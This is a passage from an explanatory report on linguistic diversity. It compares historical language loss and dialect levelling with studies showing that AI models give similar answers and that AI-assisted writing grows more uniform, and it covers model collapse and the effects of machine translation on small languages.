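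A shrinking language can also lose some of its uses while people still speak it well. Nancy Dorian, an American linguist, began fieldwork in 1963 in three fishing villages in East Sutherland, in the north of Scotland, where about 200 people spoke Gaelic. Landlords had evicted their ancestors from inland farms to make room for sheep. The families remained poor and married among themselves, and their neighbours looked down on them. The villagers were the last people in the area to speak Gaelic as well as English. By 2006, when Dorian gave the talk *Using a Private-Sphere Language for a Public-Sphere Purpose*, there were three speakers left whom she could telephone.

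Their Gaelic had names for many kinds of seaweed, for the parts of a rabbit snare and for an egg laid without a shell. It had none for the parts of a car, so people borrowed English words. Dorian thought this borrowing was healthy because it let them discuss a driving test or a hospital visit without switching languages.

People came to associate Gaelic with talking face to face to someone they knew. One fluent speaker answered the telephone, heard Gaelic and passed the receiver to her husband, saying she couldn't tell what the man was saying. The caller was an acquaintance from her own village who spoke exactly as she did. Dorian had a similar problem when the BBC filmed her for a documentary in Gaelic. She had to explain to a stranger why people abandon languages, in a dialect with no native word even for "use", and told the producer she would have to talk like "an intelligent child".

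Many linguists have held that speakers of a dying language lose the ability to vary their style at all. Allan Bell argued in 1984 that people lose the styles suited to certain listeners once they stop speaking the language to those listeners. Kasstan (2020), in *Modelling stylistic variation in threatened and under-documented languages*, tested this idea on 16 speakers of Francoprovençal near Lyon, where parents no longer pass the language on. The speakers still varied their pronunciation in socially meaningful ways. Other evidence is mixed. Kasstan cites a later study by Gal in which young people in Oberwart had learned several pronunciations of certain Hungarian sounds but used them interchangeably in casual and formal speech.

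Dorian was also sceptical of the claim, though she acknowledged that she had never set out to study style. In *Surprises in Sutherland* (2012), she recalls finding that individuals spoke very differently from one another in communities where people otherwise led very similar lives. East Sutherland is therefore good evidence that a language can end up being used for fewer purposes, but much weaker evidence that its speakers come to sound the same.

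When a language stops being used for some purposes, the change most resembles what heavy use of AI might do to a single writer. Someone who always gives complaints and job applications to a model may still write to friends in their own words but get out of practice with formal language, which is also where East Sutherland Gaelic was weakest. In Bell's terms, their audience has changed from the bank to the model, which accepts half-sentences. But the villagers could discuss a car in fluent English, whereas a writer who has lost the skill of writing formal letters may have only the model to fall back on.

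### Print and spell-checkers

Printing made written language more uniform long before computers did. Vanmassenhove notes that it helped standardise spelling and grammar, favouring dominant dialects and marginalising others. But speech could remain varied, as when a Glaswegian and a Texan both write "water" but pronounce it differently.

Standard spelling can still affect speech, partly through school. Glasgow children learn to read through Standard Scottish English, and Stuart-Smith observes that they often learn to think less of their local pronunciations as they do. People usually move towards the standard when they read aloud, but the speakers in her study said "fink" more often when reading word lists than in conversation. Seeing "think" on the page seems to have led them to replace the stigmatised local form, "hink", with the London "fink" rather than the standard pronunciation.

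Spell-checkers intervene while someone is writing, which makes them a closer precedent for AI. Vanmassenhove cites research by Petersen and colleagues suggesting that spell-checkers give an advantage to the words in their dictionaries, as in the increased popularity of "colour" over "color". Her own writing software suggested "color" instead, so the favoured spelling depends on which dictionary is installed. One word can also displace another without any software. The same researchers studied "Roentgenogram", which dominated scientific writing for much of the twentieth century before "X-ray" replaced it, probably because "X-ray" is shorter and English became the common language of science.

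Print and spell-checkers left writers free to differ in their phrasing and in what they chose to say, but a model's draft can remove those differences. The history of spelling therefore suggests that speech will stay varied, though it gives much less assurance that prose will.

### Why television didn't erase dialects

Radio and then television brought standard speech into the homes of people who spoke other dialects. Many expected regular exposure to the prestigious standard to wear away those dialects, as Stuart-Smith recounts in *The view from the couch*.

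The American linguist William Labov was among those who argued that broadcasting had no such direct effect. Dialects of American and British English remained diverse, especially in their sounds and grammar. Labov's best-known example comes from the cities around the Great Lakes, where people watched the same national television as the rest of the country, but a chain of vowel changes in the twentieth century made their speech less like everyone else's.

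Linguists outside the English-speaking world have often concluded that broadcasting contributed to dialect loss. In Germany, some attribute a widespread loss of dialect forms partly to radio, and others have made similar arguments about Danish, Dutch and Japanese. Most also mention education and greater mobility after the Second World War, which are hard to separate from broadcasting because they came at about the same time. Few researchers have compared how people speak with what they watch. Two studies in Brazil found that people with more media exposure used more standard grammar, while one in Italy found no such link.

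*Television can also be a factor in language change* (2013), by Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, compared possible influences on Glasgow adolescents' use of London sounds. One was *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London that drew about 18 million viewers a week. The paper reports that the position of a sound in a word had a very strong effect on whether the adolescents used the new form. Taking part in local street style also mattered, as did strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders*, which predicted the new sounds better than contact with friends and relatives in England did. Liking London or its accent made little or no difference.

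The speakers do not seem to have been copying the programme. They found it very hard to imitate its characters when asked, yet in their own speech they used more of the new forms than the characters did. The vowels the researchers examined showed no link with television. For the "v" of "bruvver", the link disappeared when the researchers left out one exceptionally innovative speaker. These are also correlations, so teenagers who already liked street style may have been more drawn to the programme. The researchers conclude only that, for this community, a favourite drama helped to speed up a change already under way.

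### Is a chatbot a broadcast or a conversation partner?

The usual explanation for the spread of sounds and grammar is accommodation, in which people adjust their speech to those they talk with, mostly without noticing. Repeated adjustments can add up to a lasting change in a community, though Stuart-Smith notes that nobody knows exactly how. Accommodation would explain why a neighbour can influence someone's accent more than a newsreader they only listen to.

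A chatbot replies to what the user has just written and can keep going for hours, and some people become attached to it. If engagement matters as much as the Glasgow results suggest, someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may be more open to its influence than someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets.

But two of the conditions that produced convergence in the Balkans are weak or missing with chatbots. People there adjusted their speech because they might otherwise not have been understood, whereas a chatbot can usually make sense of misspellings, slang and unfinished sentences. Balkan neighbours also changed each other's speech. A chatbot may match a user's tone during a conversation, but the next user gets the same model as before. Even if a company trains later models on its users' conversations, each person contributes a tiny share of the data. People therefore make almost all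 of any lasting adjustment, as they do with television.

A chatbot's influence on how people talk therefore falls somewhere between the two. The first effect should be on vocabulary. Linguists have always accepted that viewers pick up words and catchphrases, but they disagreed about sounds and grammar. So the evidence that people pick up words from chatbots fits what happened with broadcasting, and is not a sign that their grammar is changing too.

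Neither comparison covers the most common use of AI, which is help with writing. A model can draft someone's letter, which newsreaders and neighbours don't do. The letter can then be in the common style even if the sender's own habits haven't changed, so written language could become uniform much faster than it would through accommodation. Dialect levelling has a similar result, since people who share a language grow more alike in how they use it, but it gives little idea of how quickly AI could have this effect.

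### New words, new accents

Languages with many speakers also keep producing variety. The estimate that English gains about 8,500 words a year may partly reflect the growing number of books, because later research on the same collection of books found that vocabulary size depends mainly on the amount of text. Still, Vanmassenhove reports that new words keep appearing as the collection grows, though more slowly.

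Languages with more speakers tend to have larger vocabularies but simpler grammar. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (Blythe, 2015) cites a study of 28 grammatical features, such as the number of cases, that found less complexity in more widely spoken languages. One explanation is that adult learners struggle with complicated word forms and drop them. But Graff and colleagues found no sign that contact between languages reduces variety in those forms in particular, so the reason is unsettled.

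People in close contact can also develop new differences. Friedman and Joseph stress that Balkan languages are still diverging as well as converging. Graff and colleagues suggest that neighbours who speak related languages may feel a stronger need to distinguish themselves from one another. Even a language close to death can develop new variation. *Emergent sociolinguistic variation in severe language endangerment* describes new speakers of Francoprovençal who are developing their own pronunciations. Some linguists believe the dialects of English grew more diverse during the twentieth century, despite mass schooling and broadcasting.

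Much of this variety exists because people benefit from sounding like their own group and unlike others. AI does not remove that motive, and may strengthen it if people start to avoid phrases that sound machine-written. The motive is weak in formal letters, where few people want to sound like their friends, but stronger in conversation and private messages. Slang is probably the least at risk, because people are already using it by the time a model learns it.

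## How alike are the widely used AI models, and whose language do they favour?

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later, PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Most rivals are much smaller. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of tens of millions of users each for Anthropic and DeepSeek. It also cites an estimate that writing and practical guidance, which includes brainstorming, made up over half of all messages to ChatGPT in 2025. So when one company changes how its model phrases a condolence letter, the change affects a great many letters at once.

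The effect of AI models on the variety of human expression depends on how much the models differ from each other. People who used different models would still write differently if each company's model had its own vocabulary and ideas. But if the models give much the same answers, a user gains little variety by switching to a competitor.

### Seven models and 102 people

Most early studies of AI and creativity looked only at ChatGPT, so their results might have reflected the habits of one product. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people recruited online. In one test, respondents list unusual uses for an object, such as a fork. In another, they are given a starting word, such as "snow", and write the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the third, they name ten words that are as unrelated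 as possible. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with short answers because two stories can look alike just by using the same kind of sentence, which is less of a problem with lists.

For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer. As in the study of the 86 student essays, they turned every answer into a point in a space of meanings, then measured the distance between each pair of respondents. A distance near 0 means two answers have almost the same meaning, and a distance near 1 means they have almost nothing in common.

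| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and lower on the third.

The models' answers were still more alike than people's when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers, and when they told the models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, though the gap shrank in both cases. Five models from Meta's Llama family were, on average, hardly more alike than seven models from seven different companies, so using models from different companies added almost no variety.

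Fiction seems to follow the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that model-written stories resemble one another more than human-written stories do. The large commercial models came closer to human storytelling, but their stories lacked the variety found among human ones.

### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers scored how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from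 DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this comparison makes almost any two answers look alike. Two people writing about time will share a topic, a language and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than the fairer baseline, but by much less than the gap between 0.1 and 0.8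 suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that makes the comparison may just be reproducing its sources faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small trial, but left them out because they suspected that an AI had written most of them.

They did confirm that the river is dominant. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90% of the original study's answers that they could re-examine. The same models still produced dozens of rarer images, including a glacier and a calligrapher, but any particular user is much less likely to see one of these than the river.

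### Oak, hammer, serendipity

Counting words avoids the argument over similarity scores. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one item from each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and deserts, and finally to "pick a word". Each model answered each question eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and the Sahara 99% of the deserts. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. When they didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

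People also think of oaks first. But in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, and the models tended to leave out the answers people give second.

The models don't simply repeat the most common words. Parikh calculated that if they had chosen among the answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the leading answer would have taken 12% of the total on average. It took 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named it as a vegetable. The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement either, since the models named oak just as often when they could answer at any length.

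It matters little if every chatbot says "oak". The result is useful mainly because it is hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence of how varied the models' essays are.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared longer answers from models and people in 13 languages. They gave 23 models that anyone can download 390 requests that volunteers had already answered for a public dataset. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from two people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

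This study has weaknesses too. Only about three people answered each request, and the models' answers were four times as long as theirs. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain why one model repeats itself, but they didn't run that check on the comparison between models. Still, three studies with very different methods have found that models are more alike than people.

### Would more competitors help?

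Patel and colleagues tracked the average distance between models from different providers, using 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. It fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test of unusual uses for an object, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' requests. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that later models are closer to rival companies' models than earlier ones were.

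All these distances measure overall meaning, and Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, argue that overall meaning is only part of what makes two texts alike. They compared 18 models on 25 measures, from shared wording to the use of lists. To put such different measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

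D_within is the average distance between two answers one model gives to the same request. D_between is the distance between answers from two models, and D_random is the distance between randomly chosen answers. If N is 1, switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If N is 0, another model's answer is as different as a randomly chosen one.

For overall meaning, the distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, which gives an N of 0.91. N was only 0.34 for one measure of shared wording, and about 0.1 for the way answers open and close. The models made similar points in different words, and each opened and closed its answers in its own way.

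Qiu and colleagues then followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. The families' output became more alike in overall meaning, as Patel and colleagues had found. But the families moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them clearly changed. Those 14 included wording, vocabulary and the content of individual sentences. Each model also repeated itself more over time. Most of these models were small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

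The one-word answers also show no consistent trend. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, while the latest generation of Claude moved away from them. In some tasks, the choice of model clearly matters. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) tested replies for use in conversation-based exams and found a similarity of 0.75 to 0.78 between answers from the same model, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 between answers from different models.

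So more competitors would add some variety, mostly on the surface. If the three neighbours who write complaints, condolences and job applications each switched to a different company's model, their letters would probably differ again in length, vocabulary and greeting. But their complaints might well make the same points, which they would not have done before AI.

### Where the sameness comes from

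*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many companies probably train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, such as the public archive Common Crawl, and that they build their models to similar designs. Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that these collections contain too little writing by and about minorities, and that some of what they contain is inaccurate.

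Learning to predict the next word can then exaggerate the imbalance, because it favours what is already common. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the training data linked cooking with women 33% more often than with men, and the trained model did so 68% more often.

After this stage, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Preference tuning follows, in which human or automated raters choose between answers. This could narrow the output. If six raters in ten prefer a warm letter to a blunt one, a model gets the best average rating by writing a warm letter every time, instead of six times in ten. Jiang and colleagues also found that automated raters agreed less well with people on answers that divided human opinion, so these raters may be poor at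 rewarding a good answer that only some people like.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, think models tend towards sameness even before preference tuning, which many researchers have blamed for most of it. They took a model trained only to predict text and gave it about a thousand sample requests and answers to show what an answer should look like. These included 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. They then asked for 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five, the model kept using a particular image that had not appeared in the samples.

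Next they tried to give the model a new favourite metaphor by adding a single example, such as "time is a sandwich made in the morning". This failed, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. When the added example used an image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only after they added five to seven copies of it. Instruction tuning seems to bring out a model's existing preferences more easily than it creates new ones.

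Preference tuning still contributes, at least to the resemblance between models. Fortier and colleagues measured how much each model repeated itself, and found that preference tuning added only a little. Qiu and colleagues used two of the same model families but measured the distance between them, which shrank by about a third during preference tuning, from 0.25 to 0.17. The two results are compatible because a model can already be repetitive before raters see its answers, and the raters' choices can then make those answers more like other models' answers.

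Finally, developers often train a new model partly on the output of an existing one, which would make the new model's answers more like the older one's. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason DeepSeek's answers looked so much like OpenAI's. They can't confirm it, because the companies don't publish enough about their training.

### How *présidentes* disappeared

In model collapse, models trained on machine-made text first lose the rarest words and patterns. After enough rounds of this training, their output narrows towards the most common ones.

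The loss of rare words is easiest to see in translation, because the output can be compared with the original. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three kinds of translation system on European Parliament records in English and French. They then had each system translate the English half of the same text into French. This test was about as easy as they could make it, since the systems had already seen every sentence with its French version. The table shows how many times each form of the French word for "president" appeared.

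| | *président* (masculine) | *présidents* (masculine plural) | *présidente* (feminine) | *présidentes* (feminine plural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original French | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 |
| Older neural network | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 |
| Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 |

The feminine singular lost more than half its uses in every system, while the masculine plural, which had not been much more common, lost almost none. When the correct form was unclear, the systems produced the one that was most frequent in their training data. The feminine plural was so rare to begin with that two of the three systems never used it.

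The translations also used fewer uncommon words. Words outside the 2,000 most common made up 13.6% of the original French text, but only 10.9% to 11.7% of the translations. The system that translated best also kept the most variety on most measures, so better translation did not require the loss.

Vanmassenhove later used *présidentes* to illustrate what can happen when systems train on their own output. In the experiment, however, the systems had learned only from text written by people, and the word disappeared in a single pass. The experiment therefore demonstrates the first step of a collapse, and whether further steps follow depends on what the next system learns from.

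### How much human text is enough?

The usual reply to fears of collapse is that developers keep the human text. Without it, losses could compound. In the experiment, the Transformer produced 617 uses of *présidente* where the original had 1,490, or about 41%. If a hypothetical second system learned only from that output and kept the same proportion, and a third did the same with the second's output, the count would fall to about 255 and then to 106, and it would approach zero if the process continued.

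Now suppose that a share h of each new training set is the original human text and the rest comes from the previous system, which preserves a fraction r of the uses it has learned from. Measured against the original, the frequency of the word in the training text changes from one round to the next by the rule

next level = h + (1 − h) × r × current level

and settles at h / (1 − (1 − h)r). With r at 0.41 and half the text human, *présidente* levels off at about 63% of its original frequency. With a tenth of the text human, it levels off at 16%. Neither is zero, because the human text puts the word back every time.

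Real training is messier, and r would not stay constant. But the calculation still shows the limit of the reply, because human text stops the losses from compounding but doesn't undo the loss in each pass. Two systems lost *présidentes* even when h was 1.

Contact with people may help keep models' language varied for another reason. Vanmassenhove describes experiments in which participants had to develop an artificial language and use it to communicate. Pairs of models ended up with less varied languages than pairs of people did, but the difference shrank when a person and a model worked together. People needed words for things they wanted to tell apart, which kept the words distinct.

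The harder problem is identifying which text people wrote. Search engines came to demote pages from content farms, but Vanmassenhove doubts that AI text can be filtered as easily. Schaeffer and colleagues' failed attempt to collect human metaphors suggests how difficult this has become. Developers can keep using the enormous stock of English written before 2022, but many small languages have no such stock.

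### English underneath

The quality of AI text varies by language. Davey and colleagues cite several evaluations in which models did worse outside English. In their own tests, the smallest models produced incoherent strings of characters in Japanese and Basque. These strings count as variety because they all differ, which may partly explain why the models looked so diverse in Basque.

The better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language tended to be compared with people's. Translation quality predicted this gap far better than the complexity of the language's word forms did. Models are therefore more likely to produce bad text for speakers of small languages and good but uniform text for speakers of large ones.

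Even fluent output can carry traces of English. Vanmassenhove cites a comparison by Luo and colleagues, who found that machine translations follow the structure of the original more closely than human translations do. English word order may carry over, and models still translate idioms literally. Models can also carry stereotypes from English text into other languages. Castilho and colleagues found that models writing in Irish make up words by giving English ones an Irish spelling. Irish speakers do this too, but a model can do it in thousands of texts a day.

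Grammar also affects how much a language loses in machine translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that their translation systems did more damage to French and Spanish, where words take many forms, than to English, which has fewer forms to lose. If AI translation into Gaelic has the same problem, learners who rely on it will get the least help with the word forms that younger speakers on Skye already find difficult.

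Dialects are at a disadvantage because people seldom write them down. A Glaswegian who says "hink" or "fink" usually writes "think", so a model that learns from text gets little evidence of either pronunciation. A model can imitate many dialects if a user asks, but otherwise it usually writes the standard language because it favours common forms. Correcting text threatens dialects more directly than drafting it, because a tool that fixes grammar has to treat one variety as correct, and so can mark a sentence as an error even when it follows the rules of its dialect.

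### Where AI could add to language loss

This report has so far used language loss as a comparison, but AI could also help cause it. It could do so through the same process that replaced Hungarian in Oberwart, where people stopped using the language in one situation after another.

A family might speak a small language at home and the national language at the clinic. If the daughter asks a chatbot for homework help in the family's language, she gets a poor answer or none, so she writes in the national language instead. Soon she also uses it to ask the chatbot about football and to talk over a quarrel with a friend, conversations she might once have had with an aunt. Her parents notice which language is useful to her and may speak more of it to her younger brother. This shift would happen even if chatbots wrote the national language in many different styles.

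Vanmassenhove cites a 2013 estimate that 95% of languages are failing to move into digital use. Having many speakers is not enough to prevent this. Bengali is the seventh most spoken language, yet it isn't among the 50 languages that companies most often translate their products into. Companies that expect a return have little to gain from a language as small as Neko.

AI has probably not added much to language loss so far, though the amount is unknown. Bromham and colleagues linked language endangerment to roads and schooling before ChatGPT existed, and most of the losses they forecast come from parents who had already stopped passing on their language. Many speakers of the most endangered languages are old, and their grandchildren switched to another language before they could talk to a chatbot. The languages most exposed to AI are probably those that children still speak but that have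 little written text, because their speakers can still choose whether to keep using them.

Poor machine translation can make matters worse by contaminating the little text that exists, and Wikipedia is an obvious place for this to happen. Davey and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language to measure how much text is available in it, which is reasonable for German or Japanese. But a well-meaning volunteer who doesn't speak a small language can use a translation tool to add thousands of articles to its edition, which makes the language appear to have more usable text than it does. If the next model learns from those pages, it learns the first model's mistakes, and there may be too little human text to correct them (h in the formula above would be close to zero).

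The same technology could also relieve some of the pressure on small languages. If a model could translate reliably between a family's language and the national one, a child could do homework in either, and a grandparent could fill in a clinic form without help. People would have one less reason to give up their own language. A community reviving its language could use a model to transcribe recordings of elders or prepare reading exercises, work that otherwise falls to a few overstretched teachers.

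All of this depends on enough good text or speech for the model to learn from, and on people who can check what it produces. Irish has fluent speakers who can recognise an English word in Irish spelling. When a language has no fluent speakers left, learners may have no way to tell a word their great-grandparents used from one a model made up.

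## Does using AI make people's writing, speech and ideas more alike?

AI models tend to give similar answers, but people can ignore them, rewrite them or use them for only a single sentence. To find out whether AI makes people's expression more alike, some researchers compare the work of many people who used it with the work of many who didn't. Others compare texts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

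### How to measure likeness

For likeness of meaning, most researchers use cosine similarity. As in the studies of models, each text becomes a point in a space of meanings, and an arrow runs to that point from a fixed origin. For two arrows a and b, the similarity is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers calculate it for every pair of texts and average the results. If 24 people answer the same question, there are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs.

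Researchers can measure how much style varies by scoring each text on a feature, such as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and then calculating the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The average and the variance can move in opposite directions, as in this made-up example.

| Share of different words | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average | Variance |
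|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0067 |
| With AI | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.0003 |

All three now write with a richer vocabulary, even Carla, who had the richest to begin with. But the differences between them have almost disappeared.

Both methods can mislead. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, a comparison of 18 models by Qiu and colleagues, showed that texts can be similar in overall meaning but differ in wording. The title of a 2026 paper states another objection: *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. If people write longer texts with AI than without it, a change in length could be mistaken for a change in variety.

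Many studies count words that AI models use more than people do, such as "delve". These counts can show that AI has influenced people, but not that people have become more alike. If one speaker in a hundred starts using "delve" without dropping any other word, the group's vocabulary has grown.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In an early experiment, Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with the help of a model tuned to follow instructions. The essays became less diverse across writers, as Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*

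Doshi and Hauser then tested short stories, with 293 writers. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from an AI model, and some could get up to five. Lee (2026) reports the results in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on this research. Raters judged stories by writers offered up to five ideas to be 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories by writers who worked alone. The less creative writers gained most. But stories written with AI ideas were more like each other than stories written without them. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range found among the unaided stories for writers offered one idea, and by 8.9% for those offered up to five. Offering more ideas hardly reduced the similarity, presumably because all the ideas came from the same model.

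Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found the same pattern in brainstorming, where ChatGPT users each produced more ideas but the group's ideas were more alike. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), this happened because the model proposed similar ideas to different users.

Lee reports that by 2026 de Rooij and Biskjaer had combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI, and had found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. This is an average, so the effect could be large in some tasks and absent in others, depending on what the AI does for the user.

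### When people choose how much help to take

Abdulhai and colleagues, who compared how students and models revised 86 essays, also ran a trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write without AI, and 55 had a chatbot beside the text that they could use as they liked. Of those 55, 27 used it to generate much of their essay and 28 used it to generate little or none, including 12 who refused to let it write any.

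Extensive use of AI was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice, though they had been free to write it themselves.

The researchers randomly chose who could use AI, but participants chose how much to use it. People who had no strong view about money may have been more likely to let AI write their essay, so the trial can't show that the model caused all of the extra neutrality. More neutrality also doesn't always mean less variety. Suppose that of 100 unaided essays, 40 answer yes, 40 answer no and 20 stay neutral. A 70% rise in neutral essays would make 34 neutral and leave 33 on each side, so the three positions would be more evenly represented, although fewer people would be arguing for either side.

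AI may also affect which considerations people raise. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, where AI had generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. Those reviews gave less weight to whether a paper was clear and important, and more to whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale. Their scores were also one point higher on average. Reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient or more hurried, which could partly explain these differences. But if three people review a paper with the same model, its author may get nearly the same opinion from each of them.

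### A thousand stories with one editor

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Asia summarised, is the largest study on style, covering more than 880,000 texts. It combines AI rewrites of existing texts with a separate analysis of how published writing changed over several years. Its best-known result, a fall of 21% to 50% in the variance of writing complexity, comes from the rewrites.

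For that test, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote them under plain instructions, such as to rephrase the text or use the best grammar. The researchers gave every text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four describe its vocabulary, such as how many words occur only once, and the fifth is the typical distance between grammatically linked words. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how much the variance of these scores changed under two of the instructions.

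| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

Style became less varied in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though Gemini's 16% drop in variety is small enough to be chance. In the other comparison, Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts and made them more varied. So rewriting usually makes style less varied, but not with every model and instruction.

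These models are also old, and they rewrote each text in full, with no author involved to restore any of the original wording. The figures therefore show what happens if people accept every change, which many of Abdulhai and colleagues' participants did not do.

The rewriting seemed to preserve meaning. Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its rewritten version, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. But a whole essay's score could stay high even if its conclusion were reversed. The student's essay came back from a grammar check saying that the drawbacks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed its conclusion but kept the same topic and much of the same vocabulary.

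### What a text reveals about its author

Sourati and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting removed traces of the author. They used texts by people whose age, political party, personality or values were known from public records or questionnaires. They trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. The scores below combine the share of cases a program identifies with the share of its guesses that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

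| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Political party | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Personality | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Empathy | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Moral values | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The programs still did better than guessing on every trait. They lost nearly all of that advantage for age but less than half of it for party.

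The programs' mistakes were also systematic. After AI rewrote the texts, the programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats, women for men and younger people for older ones, and they underestimated how empathetic most writers were. Rewriting removed only some of the clues. In the original speeches of members of Congress, men and women differed in how often they used words for negative emotions, and rewriting mostly erased this difference. But neurotic writers still used more of those words than others did.

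The programs were trained only on unedited text, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. A program trained on rewritten texts might find clues that these missed. Some people may also welcome the change, since an employer can't discriminate on a trait that an application no longer reveals. The change still resembles dialect levelling, which makes it harder to tell from someone's speech where they come from.

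### Indian writers with American suggestions

Pressure from a dominant culture is central to language shift, and one experiment comes close to testing whether AI exerts similar pressure. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o's suggestions for finishing their sentences, shown in grey as in many email programs. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

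The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country, by about the same amount in both. The texts were of similar length in all the groups, so the objection about length is weak here. The tests within each country overstate how certain the results are, because they treated every pair of texts as separate evidence, even though all 3,624 pairs for India came from just 60 people.

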